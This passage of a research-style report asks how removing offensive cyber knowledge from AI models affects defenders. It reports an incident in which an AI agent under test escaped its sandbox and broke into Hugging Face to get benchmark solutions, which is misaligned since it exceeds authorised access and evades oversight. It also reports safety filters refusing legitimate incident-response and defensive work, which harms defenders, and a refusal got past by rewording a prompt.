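The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which started at 43.10%, gives about 28%. GUARD-IT's score is below that, so the model may also have lost some harmless knowledge, although the difference is small. Ranking methods by the lowest score will favour those that remove harmless knowledge along with the harmful.

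Easley and Farquhar found that after RMU, an unlearning method, the model often produced strings of nonsense when it reached a subject it had been trained to forget. This output is useless to an analyst, but it is easier to notice than a fluent wrong answer.

Unlearning also doesn't remove the knowledge the way filtering does. Turani and colleagues state that with GUARD-IT the forgotten material stays in the model, and that anyone who can switch the system off gets it back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main families of unlearning methods and concludes that none produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the material.

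This difference could matter a lot to a defender who wants to supply the missing facts. A document can fill the gap in a filtered model, but an unlearned model has a mechanism that suppresses the subject itself, and pasting in a report on an exploit makes the prompt look more like that subject. With a system like GUARD-IT, the document could plausibly make the answer worse. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar with circuit breaking in biology, but nobody seems to have tested this with security documents.

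WMDP-Cyber consists mostly of lookup tasks. A model that fails it has lost access to recorded facts, or behaves as if it had. The test doesn't show whether the model can still read an unfamiliar program and work out what it does.

### Commercial models with less cyber training

The closest thing to a test on a large model is Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5, from which it withheld cyber training, with the stronger Mythos 5.

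One comparison used programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source software. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored on nearly the same share of targets, 79.4% and 80%, but Opus 5 built only 4 full exploits, while Mythos 5 built 13. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 built 131 exploits out of a possible 250, and Mythos 5 built 221.

In a third result, however, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the two models had similar ability when they attacked simulated networks. Moving through a network is as much a part of offensive cyber knowledge as writing an exploit. The models may have performed similarly because breaking into a simulated network mostly requires patiently trying known methods and keeping track of what has been learned, which a general model trained for long tasks can do anyway. Exploiting a browser requires getting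 around protections designed specifically to stop exploits, so practice probably matters more there.

One serious limit of the comparison is that the models differ in more than their cyber training. Mythos 5 is the more capable model, which may explain some of the difference in exploits, although the near tie at finding flaws suggests that general ability isn't the whole explanation.

The more important limit is that Anthropic withheld training but didn't filter the data. Opus 5's general training data could have included thousands of exploit write-ups and CVE records. Opus 5's results therefore show what a model can do when it has been trained on text about attacks but not on carrying them out. A filtered model would have had neither kind of training, so it should do worse than Opus 5, though no one knows by how much. The same caution applies to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

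Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret because Anthropic's attempts to reduce its cyber ability could have involved anything from dropping practice tasks to discouraging the model from writing exploits, and each method would leave a different gap.

### Facts, skills and judgment

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not on general tendencies, which a model can pick up from almost anything. This may explain why filtering had good results in biology even though earlier studies found that filtering toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour.

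Much offensive cyber knowledge consists of specific facts, such as the number assigned to a vulnerability, which malware uses a certain registry key, or the address a criminal group used last spring. Each of these facts appears in relatively few documents, and a model that has never seen them can't work them out, however capable it is. A good training-data filter should therefore keep a model from learning them.

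A model without offensive knowledge can still find flaws in source code. For example, a program that copies 100 characters into a space meant for 50 has a bug, and a model that understands the code can see it. The model may not know that attackers call this a buffer overflow or how they exploit it, but it can point to the line and suggest a fix. To remove this ability, a developer would have to make the model worse at programming. Opus 5's results are consistent with this, since it found flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 without being deliberately trained to do so.

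Building exploits falls somewhere in between. It takes programming skill, documented tricks for defeating particular protections, and a lot of trial and error. A filter would remove the tricks but leave the programming skill. Documents could restore the tricks but not the practice gained through trial and error, which is where Opus 5 seems to have fallen behind.

If this division is roughly right, existing sources can probably fill much of the gap. A filtered model would mainly lose recorded facts, which catalogues and databases supply, and would keep the general skill with code, which they can't supply. This is awkward for the developer, because an attacker can look up the same facts and can use the model to find flaws, just as a program's maintainers can. Filtering would separate offence from defence only partially, at the point where someone turns a flaw into a working attack. Penetration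 testers need help at that point, so they would lose more than programmers who want to patch their own code.

Incident responders and malware analysts also need judgment that comes from having seen or read about hundreds of intrusions. An experienced responder who sees a printer driver running from a temporary folder feels that something is wrong before being able to say which attack it resembles. Responders can't look this judgment up, and being good at programming doesn't provide it. A language model could presumably learn something like it from the many published accounts of real break-ins, which were among the documents that ShayBenMoshe considered removing.

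No experiment has tested whether a filtered model loses this judgment, or whether a few well-chosen reports in the prompt would restore it. The biology and medical tests can't show either, because they mostly measure factual knowledge. A suitable test would give filtered and unfiltered models the same reference documents and the same logs from an unfamiliar intrusion, then compare their explanations.

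## What defenders ask general models to do

Nobody has run that test, but records of everyday questions and cases where a model refused to help provide good evidence of what defenders ask general models to do. This section starts with the everyday questions because many of them don't involve offensive knowledge.

### Everyday questions

Many defenders work in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches networks around the clock and investigates alerts from its tools. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) classified 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks.

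The largest group of questions, 31%, was about commands. Typically, an analyst pasted one in and asked what it did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as making an incident description clearer, and 11% were about code, scripts or search patterns. Analysts asked less often about malware files, network traffic and attackers' methods.

The researchers also classified how analysts phrased their questions, which gives a rough idea of how many wanted facts, explanations or decisions. About 15% of questions asked for a definition, which is usually a lookup task. About 21% asked what something does and 14% asked for an explanation, so roughly a third called for interpretation. Only about 4% asked the model for a verdict, such as whether a command was malicious. Only seven analysts in the command group asked for a verdict, so most of these questions must have come from outside that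 group.

Some of the requests for interpretation were probably lookups in practice, because Microsoft's manuals explain many standard commands.

A filtered model should do well on much of this. Fixing an analyst's grammar takes no offensive knowledge, and explaining a command mostly takes knowledge of the operating system. For example, a filtered model with sound technical knowledge could explain that a command downloads a program and runs it in memory without saving it to disk. But it might not be able to add that intruders like this method because it leaves no file for antivirus software to scan, which the analyst also needs to know. GPT-4's answers often covered both, breaking the command into its parts and then pointing out anything suspicious.

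Singh and colleagues conclude from the 4% figure that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. They may be right, but the study's set-up could also explain part of the figure. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often had too little evidence to judge an alert. The participants were volunteers, and 24 of the 45 held a front-line job that consists largely of sorting alerts. One participant asked about 600 of the questions, although excluding them didn't change which tasks were most common. The study did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct.

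The model is also old. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that ran the study, plans a follow-up using two years of data (*AI cybersecurity study*). More recent interviews suggest that analysts are still cautious about giving models the harder work. Thurner, Jost and Horstmann (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners who had used language models and identified 15 uses. The practitioners valued the models for writing reports and summarizing threat intelligence, but mostly rejected them for detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. They blamed this less on the models than on their organizations' lack of readiness and people's tendency to rely too much on the output.

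There is some basis for the caution. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, cites earlier research with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that research, incident summaries that a model wrote by itself often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts produced with the model's help were easier to read and could save effort.

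In ordinary SOC work, analysts have been slowest to hand over to general models the tasks that depend most on understanding attacks. A team like that would lose fairly little if its general model had no knowledge of hacking, but a team that has handed those tasks over would lose much more. In July 2026, one team that had done so had its usual models refuse to help.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

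The intruder at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require turning known software flaws into working exploits. The agent apparently inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions and went to get them. It escaped from OpenAI's test environment, took over a poorly secured system elsewhere as a base, and then got into Hugging Face through the software that processes user-uploaded datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, which dates the agent's first action to 9 July and its last to 13 July. The agent spent about two and a half days inside the company's network, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

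Hugging Face already used language models to sort security alerts, and the models helped reveal the intrusion, though not as quickly as they should have. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the company's AI security system connected the warning signs but failed to alert the staff on call. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

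The responders then had to work out what the agent had done. While shutting it out, they recovered some of its logs from the system it had used as a base and matched them against Hugging Face's records. This gave them about 17,600 recorded events. They urgently needed to know which passwords and access keys the agent had taken, because the company had to replace them all.

The logs were hard to read because the agent had disguised much of its traffic by cutting data into pieces, scrambling them with a key and compressing the result. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a detailed summary by the IT company noze, reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets. The responders found the rest after they reproduced the key and unscrambled the data.

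Hugging Face first sent this material to leading commercial models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and that the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. The disclosure didn't name the models, but the technical timeline of 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). According to noze's summary, the filters treated analysing an exploit the same way as launching one.

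The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Using AI agents for the analysis, the team decoded most of the disguised material and reconstructed the order of events. It also extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials that the agent had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the stolen credentials and the attacker's data never left the company.

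The responders found that the agent had opened five datasets that seemed connected to the test solutions, and no other customer content. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an incident. It said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was giving feedback to the providers.

The time saved is Hugging Face's own estimate, since nobody did the same analysis by hand for comparison, but it is plausible given the number of events. Hugging Face also has an interest in the lesson it drew, because its business is built around openly available models.

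Very little of this work involved looking things up. The attack was new, so no threat report could have listed what this agent had stolen. A catalogue like ATT&CK could have named many of its steps, which followed a standard pattern of exploring the network, setting up a channel for remote commands and spreading to other machines. Hugging Face judged that the weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human attacker could have found them. But the responders couldn't have used the names of the steps to tell which of the 17,000 events mattered.

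Most of the work was interpretation, and parts of it needed more offensive knowledge than others. Unscrambling the data is largely a programming problem, so a filtered model that was good at code could probably have helped once it had the key. The agent also passed messages to itself through public datasets on Hugging Face's platform, and a model that knows nothing about how intruders communicate might not recognize an odd file in a dataset as a message. The team also did a little construction, using GLM-5.2 to build an interface for exploring the record of the attack.

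### Requests that models refused

The best figures on how often models refuse defenders come from Campbell and colleagues, who studied 2,390 prompts from the student defence competition. By their count, the models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%.

The rates varied widely by task. The researchers used a program to sort prompts into eight categories by keyword. The table shows five of the categories, with some of the keywords for each.

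| Task | Refused | Examples of sorting words |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% | harden, lock down, security baseline |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% | malware, ransomware, decompile |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% | vulnerability, CVE, exploit |
| Incident response | 18.9% | incident, breach, forensic |
| Log analysis | 0% | parse log, audit log |

System hardening means tightening a computer's settings to make it harder to break into. Its place at the top is surprising because it is among the most defensive kinds of security work.

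All of these rates are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals with a program that counted any response containing certain phrases. Some were clear refusals, such as "I can't help", but the list also included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A model that correctly told a student that a file was potentially malicious would have counted as refusing, which may have inflated the figure for malware analysis in particular. When three of the researchers read a sample of 200 responses, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had counted 50%. The researchers describe their published rates as upper bounds.

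In the study's best-known result, the models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained at least one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", against 11.2% of the rest. Even so, defenders could not prevent most refusals by avoiding these words. The percentages imply that only about 5% of prompts contained any of them, and that these prompts account for roughly 40 of the 291 refusals.

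A further analysis supports this. The researchers trained simple programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the attack words and any claims of authorization scored 0.57, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have reacted to how much the whole request resembled an attack, and a defender can't easily remove that resemblance without changing the question.

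The way the researchers sorted the prompts explains much of the apparent conflict between the zero for log analysis and Hugging Face's experience, in which providers blocked exactly that kind of work. Their program put each prompt in the first category it matched, and it checked log analysis last. It would have filed a request to search a log for signs of a breach under incident response, and a request to find failed passwords in a log under credential management. That left the log-analysis category with requests that mentioned little or nothing to do with attacks. Hugging Face's requests would almost certainly have ended up in another category, and they also contained thousands of an attacker's real commands. The zero shows that models helped with logs when nothing in the request looked like an attack, which is of little use to an incident responder.

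These rates come from 2024 models, and newer models themselves refuse far less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives a refusal rate of 0.09% for harmless requests on sensitive subjects. But that figure covers 16 policy areas, of which cybersecurity is at most a small part, and Anthropic measured it without the separate safety filters that are now the main obstacle for defenders.

Opus 5's filters run a quick check on the model's internal activity during every conversation and send anything flagged to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic classes incident response, containment and patching known flaws as harmless, so the filters are supposed to let them through. To test this, Anthropic had an AI model pick out the purely defensive conversations from a set of real ones on cyber topics. Opus 5's filters blocked significantly fewer of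 these than the filters on Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time.

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, so the Opus model that had refused was an earlier one. Opus 5 might have done better, but its filters still block exploit development. A log full of live exploit code could look a lot like exploit development, so the filters might still stop responders without vetted access.

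### What a refusal can show about missing knowledge

The tasks that models refuse partly overlap with the tasks that a filtered model would do badly, because a request usually looks like an attack when it involves the details of one. Malware analysis and vulnerability assessment have high refusal rates, and both draw on offensive knowledge. The Hugging Face case adds intrusion reconstruction to the list. Refusals are useful evidence of what defenders want because they come from real requests, and researchers would otherwise have to guess.

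But a refusal shows how a request looks to the model or its filter, not what knowledge the answer requires. One student in the competition wanted a program to train a team by scanning every web application on a network and trying default passwords every five seconds. Llama 3.3 refused. After the researchers changed "competition try-out" to "challenge" and slightly altered the stated purpose, the model outlined how to write the program, which showed that it already had the knowledge. A model that lacks offensive cyber knowledge might well manage the same task, because writing a program that sends login requests on a timer takes ordinary programming skill and hardly any knowledge of hacking.

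System hardening is probably similar. The steps for disabling an unneeded service or restricting an account are in the manufacturer's documentation, which a careful filter would leave in the training data. Knowing which settings intruders abuse most would help an administrator decide where to start, but published checklists already partly rank those settings. A filtered model may therefore handle hardening fairly well, even though it is the task with the highest refusal rate.

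A filtered model would have no reason to refuse log analysis, and could probably explain each line of a log correctly. But it might still fail to see that a new account, a disabled backup and a large upload at three in the morning together indicate an intrusion. Finding this weakness would require checking the model's answers against what had really happened.

GLM-5.2's success also provides little evidence about filtered models, because GLM-5.2 presumably learned about attacks from its training data, as most models do. Hugging Face's experience shows that a model with knowledge of attacks can save responders days of work if it doesn't refuse to help. It is unknown how much of that help depended on the knowledge and how much on the ability to read code quickly and continuously.

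The incident suggests one reason for optimism about these substitutes. Most of the facts the responders needed were in the logs, and a filtered model would have had them in its prompt, as GLM-5.2 did. The filtered model might have lacked background, such as what a remote command channel looks like or why an intruder would leave decoys. This background changes slowly and is widely published, so it is easier to supply from a reference source than the details of a new attack. It is much less certain whether a model can apply it to 17,000 events after reading about it for the first time.

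The evidence is thinnest for penetration testers. The SOC studies cover people who watch networks and investigate alerts, and the competition prompts came from students defending systems. Neither group mainly builds exploits, the task at which withheld training seems to have weakened Opus 5 the most. Models refuse some of penetration testers' requests too, but nobody has published a comparable record of what testers ask for.

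## Catalogues of attacker behaviour and vendor threat reports

ATT&CK and reports from security vendors contain much of the background knowledge that Hugging Face's responders needed. Most of these sources are written for people who already work in security, so their value as substitutes depends on how well a less knowledgeable person or a filtered model could use them.

### How ATT&CK is built

ATT&CK sorts attacks first by tactic, which is the attacker's aim (such as staying on a machine after a restart), and then by technique, which is a way of achieving that aim. A procedure is an observed case of a particular group or piece of malware using a technique.

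The catalogue has separate parts for company networks (called Enterprise), mobile phones and industrial control systems. The table shows the main contents of the Enterprise part in the current version, version 20, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October 2026.

| Type of entry | What it records | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | An attacker's aim | 15 |
| Technique | A way of achieving the aim | 227 |
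| Sub-technique | A narrower form of a technique | 479 |
| Group | A known attacker | 178 |
| Software | Malware or a tool that attackers use | 842 |
| Campaign | A particular series of attacks | 57 |
| Mitigation | A measure that makes techniques harder to use | 44 |
| Detection strategy | A general approach to noticing a technique | 703 |
| Analytic | Detection logic for one kind of system | 1,770 |

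MITRE introduced the detection strategies and analytics in version 18, in October 2025, as ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) reports. There is now almost one strategy for every technique and sub-technique. According to MITRE's April *Updates* (2026), the biggest changes in version 19, released that month, included splitting the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Version 20 added techniques that involve AI, along with campaigns such as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

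MITRE maintains the catalogue and credits twelve outside contributors to version 20, three of them from the Japanese technology company NEC and its Indian branch. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) set up an independent advisory council to support the catalogue in the long term. MITRE describes the evidence as "real-world observations". In practice, the procedures on a technique's page cite published reports, so a reader can go from the technique to an account of the incident. Because the catalogue relies on these reports, an attack appears there only after someone has noticed it, understood it and published an account.

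### From an entry to a search

Suppose the responder with the accountant's laptop suspects that the intruder cleared its logs. ATT&CK covers log clearing under a technique called Indicator Removal. Windows has a built-in program for managing logs, wevtutil, so the responder could search the company's monitoring records for any use of wevtutil to clear logs.

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a rule for detecting log clearing from Carbon Black, a product that monitors computers for attacks. The rule matches when wevtutil runs with a command that starts with "cl", for "clear log", unless the command contains either of two pieces of text found in legitimate use. One relates to the software that installs Microsoft Office, and the other refers to a log file belonging to a remote-access program.

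ATT&CK describes the behaviour a responder should look for. The responder can search for it only if the company has kept records of the commands run on its machines, so they also need to know whether the company makes these records and how long it keeps them.

The two exceptions come from experience with normal computers. A responder who wrote the search from the entry alone would leave them out, and would then have to work out why the results included so many healthy machines.

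Suppose the search finds three cases. An administrator cleared a log to free up space, a script cleared one during an installation, and someone using the accountant's account cleared one at two in the morning. To judge which of these, if any, was an intruder's work, the responder needs some knowledge of the people and the company, and a sense of what an intruder would want to hide, because the catalogue entry doesn't distinguish between them.

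Responders also have to interpret an empty result. The rule covers only wevtutil, and an intruder could clear the logs with PowerShell, another standard Windows tool. A responder who doesn't know this may conclude that nobody cleared them.

A filtered model with the entry in its prompt could probably write the basic search, which is a small programming task once the behaviour has been described. It would be less likely to include the exceptions or the other ways to clear a log, unless its general knowledge of Windows covered them. If a model instead refuses to help, the responder loses only time, because ATT&CK is public and the responder can read it and write the search by hand.

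Companies that make detection products have to do the same work for the whole catalogue. Virkud and colleagues examined the rules that Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic provided in October 2022, when the researchers counted 191 Enterprise techniques in the catalogue. Each product had rules for about half of the techniques (48% to 55%). When the researchers counted only rules that the vendor had rated high-risk, coverage fell to about a quarter for Splunk and Elastic.

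Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. For 21 of these, the researchers judged the suggested detection methods ineffective, and in 14 cases MITRE acknowledged the problem in its own entry. Other techniques, such as studying a company's staff on social media, happen out of reach of software that monitors the company's computers.

The researchers also looked at 37 named threats, such as specific malware or vulnerabilities, that at least two of the products had rules for. The vendors often labelled their rules for the same threat with different techniques, and each label could be justified. So two analysts could reach different conclusions about the same attack because their employers had bought different products. The study predates MITRE's new detection entries, which may have fixed some of the vaguer guidance. But more detailed guidance wouldn't make analysts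 agree on which label fits.

The labels also need updating. After MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic, Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explained how customers could find their custom rules and move them to the new tactics.

### What a vendor report contains

Vendor reports are more specific than ATT&CK, but most are available only to paying customers, whose contracts forbid sharing them. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues gained access for *A different cup of TI?* (2020) when one of them interned at an organization that subscribed to two leading vendors. They analysed 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018, and interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence, most of them in the Netherlands.

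A malware report gives the results of taking a malicious file apart. A threat report describes a group's goals and usual methods, and shorter advisories cover current events, such as attackers starting to use a particular software flaw. Vendors label their reports with the industry concerned and, in about a third of cases, the group they think is responsible. They attach indicators that customers can load into their monitoring systems, each rated by how sure the vendor is that it is malicious. Customers can also ask the vendor's analysts questions, such as whether a group has been active in their region.

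Subscriptions from the leading vendors cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, although one customer negotiated a price down to a tenth. The head of a bank's intelligence team put the team's total cost at €1 million to €1.5 million a year, with six or seven staff. Two or three feeds at about €125,000 each made up a minority of that, so the bank spent more on people to use the intelligence than on the intelligence. A smaller company cannot afford the feeds or the staff. A manager at a Japanese research institute thought that free sources should be enough for the security operations centre of a medium-sized company, and that paid reports mainly suit larger organizations that want much more detail.

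The indicators in a report usually stop being useful much sooner than its descriptions of behaviour. An attacker can abandon an internet address in minutes, and someone else may be using it a month later, so feeds often drop an address after a fixed period, such as 30 or 90 days. A file hash stays accurate because the file it identifies stays malicious, but an attacker can get a new hash by changing a single byte of the file. Behaviour is harder to change. Intruders still use Run keys years after MITRE published its page on them, because Windows still reads those keys at login.

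David Bianco, who coined "the safety penalty", made this point years earlier with his "Pyramid of Pain". It ranks what defenders can detect by how hard it is for attackers to change, with file hashes at the bottom and methods at the top. *What's wrong with Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a 2020 essay, complains that most shared intelligence comes from the bottom of the pyramid, partly because full descriptions of methods are hard to share in machine-readable form.

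Software can match an indicator, such as an address, against a list without anyone understanding the attack. Descriptions of attacker behaviour stay useful for longer, but they are harder to use because the reader usually has to judge whether activity on a real network fits the description.

### How much the feeds miss

Threat feeds are useful only if they contain the right indicators. Bouwman and colleagues compared two vendors' indicators for 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both vendors' data, depending on the type. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first, on average, although this figure is based on only 44 indicators.

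The two vendors may monitor different customers' networks or disagree about which attacks belong to which group, so low overlap doesn't prove that either did poor work. But if each had found most of what a group was using, their lists should have overlapped far more.

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) provides the most detailed measurements of free and cheaper sources. The researchers collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes from December 2017 to July 2018. They estimated coverage using a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. There is little legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so a machine that contacts many of them is probably scanning the internet for targets.

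Over three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses. Together, the nine feeds that listed scanners contained less than 2% of them. The feeds contained about 10% of the scanners that had probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. Most of these feeds typically listed an address one to three days after the telescope had recorded it, and the slowest took almost nine days.

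Twenty-one of the 47 feeds also wrongly included addresses belonging to popular websites or to the servers that support them. One list of malware addresses included GitHub, where programmers store code, so a company that blocked everything on the list would have cut its developers off from the site. Li and colleagues conclude that an inaccurate feed with good coverage can still suit an analyst who investigates by hand and can discard the errors, but a firewall that blocks addresses automatically needs an accurate feed.

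These measurements are old, and scanning is one of the crudest kinds of attack, so the percentages may not apply to careful intruders or to today's feeds. The general pattern is probably more durable, because Li and colleagues found much the same in data from 2016. Feeds can also provide more new information on a narrow subject. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large community that shared malicious web domains. Existing detection services had already identified 58.4% of all the domains on the community's list when it added them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19.

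An address missing from every feed may still belong to an attacker, so defenders have to judge it by its behaviour.

Filtering a model's training data makes little difference to this problem. If a model finished training months ago, its training data can't include an address that an attacker started using last week, so defenders who want current indicators need a feed whether or not the developer filtered the data. Filtering removes knowledge that changes more slowly, which ATT&CK and the text of vendor reports cover better than the feeds do.

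### Whether a catalogue is enough

The main doubts about relying on ATT&CK concern what gets into it and how precisely it describes an attack.

Many attacks never lead to a public report. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 people who produce threat intelligence at five organizations. Seventeen had difficulty ensuring that what they shared didn't expose private information about people or organizations. The paper also cites a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared intelligence. Bouwman and colleagues found that most vendors publish only a small fraction of their reports, and do so for marketing. The public record that ATT&CK draws on therefore depends partly on what vendors chose to publish.

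The coverage may also reflect who pays for the reports. Those that Bouwman and colleagues examined dealt mostly with threats to governments, armed forces and financial companies, which are probably a large part of the vendors' customer base. However, the third most common subject was civil society, including charities and campaign groups that could hardly afford a subscription, so customers' interests seem to explain only some of the coverage.

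The catalogue also lags behind new methods. MITRE publishes a major version about every six months, and its *Version History* says the smaller releases in between correct errors and don't usually add new content. If someone first describes a method publicly in May, MITRE normally won't add it until October. This delay matters less because most intrusions reuse old methods. Even the AI agent that broke into Hugging Face mostly took familiar steps.

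Generality is a more serious limit in everyday work. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) labelled the techniques in 83 reports on real incidents. The most common label, at 11.3% of the total, was Command and Scripting Interpreter, meaning the attacker ran commands or scripts. Administrators do that all day, so knowing that intruders do it is useful background but doesn't help much in telling an intruder's commands from an administrator's.

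The best reply to these objections is that readers can check a published page and MITRE can correct it. MITRE also keeps dated copies of old versions, so an analyst can look up what an entry contained when a colleague relied on it. A filtered model that works from the catalogue has the same advantage, because it can cite the passage it used.

Vendor reports are harder to trace to their sources than catalogue entries. *What's wrong with Cyber Threat Intelligence* points out that customers usually don't know how a vendor reached a judgment or where its monitoring equipment is. Even when a catalogue entry is traceable and accurate, an analyst can still apply it to the wrong evidence.

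### How well models read threat reports

Several recent benchmarks test whether a model can match a description of an attack to the right ATT&CK technique. None used filtered models, but they give some idea of how far access to the catalogue makes up for other weaknesses.

Ryan and colleagues gave seven open-weight models 2,076 sentences from the incident reports, together with a list of 211 technique names. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. The best model scored 0.22 out of a possible 1.

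They then built a system that looked up the five most relevant passages in ATT&CK's documentation for each sentence and added them to the prompt. With this help, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.32, compared with no more than 0.21 without it. It found 41% of the correct labels, but only 27% of the labels it gave were right. The documentation helped the model find techniques it would otherwise have missed, but was much less help in rejecting techniques that merely sounded similar.

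Some of the mistakes came from matching words instead of meaning. One sentence said an attacker had "staged" ransomware on several machines, that is, copied it there ready for use. A model labelled this Data Staged, a technique for gathering stolen data in one place before sending it out. A person who knew how ransomware attacks usually unfold, or a model with good general understanding and enough context, would be unlikely to make this mistake.

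These low scores are weak evidence about the best current models, because the researchers tested older models in compressed form and many of the sentences were hard to label out of context. Even the human labellers often disagreed. After several rounds of checking, their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, so some of the difficulty comes from ATT&CK's overlapping categories.

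The task is also easier in one respect when the model is given a sentence from a report, because an analyst has already worked out what happened. Vasan and colleagues tested newer models on the evidence that comes before the report. They ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox and re-enacted five real intrusions on a small test network. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 to pick out the attacker's traces and name the techniques.

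The models separated malicious traces from normal activity better than fixed rules did, and recognized techniques the rules missed. But they found only a fraction of the indicators human analysts had marked, and repeatedly had trouble tying the techniques they named to specific evidence. They did better at removing a victim's details from a report and converting findings into a standard file format. Those tasks rely mostly on careful reading and formatting, so a filtered model might do them nearly as well.

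All three models were presumably trained on a great deal of text about attacks, so a lack of offensive knowledge is probably not the main reason they struggled with the evidence. A filtered model with the whole catalogue in its prompt would face the same difficulty and would also have less background knowledge of attacks. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark based on the work of threat researchers, also treats background knowledge as part of the job. It requires models to write profiles of attackers by combining an article with "broader domain knowledge".

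Reading more reports might not teach a model to interpret evidence either, because organizations almost never release the logs and other evidence behind the conclusions they publish. Vasan and colleagues had to create their own test data for this reason.

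## Vulnerability databases, exploit collections and testing tools

Attack catalogues and threat reports describe how intruders behave. A hospital's IT administrator often has a more immediate need to know whether the hospital's software has flaws an intruder could use, and which to fix first. Public vulnerability databases provide part of that information, and testing tools provide some of the rest.

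### One flaw in four sources

The security company Fortinet sells firewalls that many organizations also use to let staff connect from home. CVE-2018-13379 is a flaw in the web page where those staff log in. It let anyone who could reach the page download files from the device, including users' passwords. Fortinet released a fix in May 2019, but many owners were slow to install it, and attackers were using the flaw by August. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, shows that people were still trying to exploit it on decoy machines in the first week of September 2026.

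The CVE record lists the flaw's number, a short description, the affected versions and a link to Fortinet's notice. The number may be the most useful part, because it lets the administrator, Fortinet and the maker of a scanning tool be sure they mean the same flaw.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes in every CVE record and adds details, which NIST calls enrichment. According to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026), these include a severity score and the software configurations known to be affected. The Fortinet flaw scores 9.8 out of 10. The score describes the flaw in general, so it is the same for a firewall that faces the internet as for a spare one in storage. The list of affected software is at least as valuable as the score, because a program can compare it with the hospital's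 inventory and raise an alert without anyone reading the record.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that have been used in real attacks and sets a date by which US federal agencies must deal with each one. CISA included the Fortinet flaw when it launched the catalogue in November 2021, more than two years after the attacks began. It normally lists newer flaws much sooner, but only after somebody has noticed an attack, so attackers may be using a flaw that isn't listed.

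The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the estimates daily and bases them on evidence such as whether exploit code is public. The Fortinet flaw scores near the top of the scale, but that adds little after seven years of attacks. The score is more useful for ranking the thousands of flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. Like the severity score, it isn't specific to one hospital.

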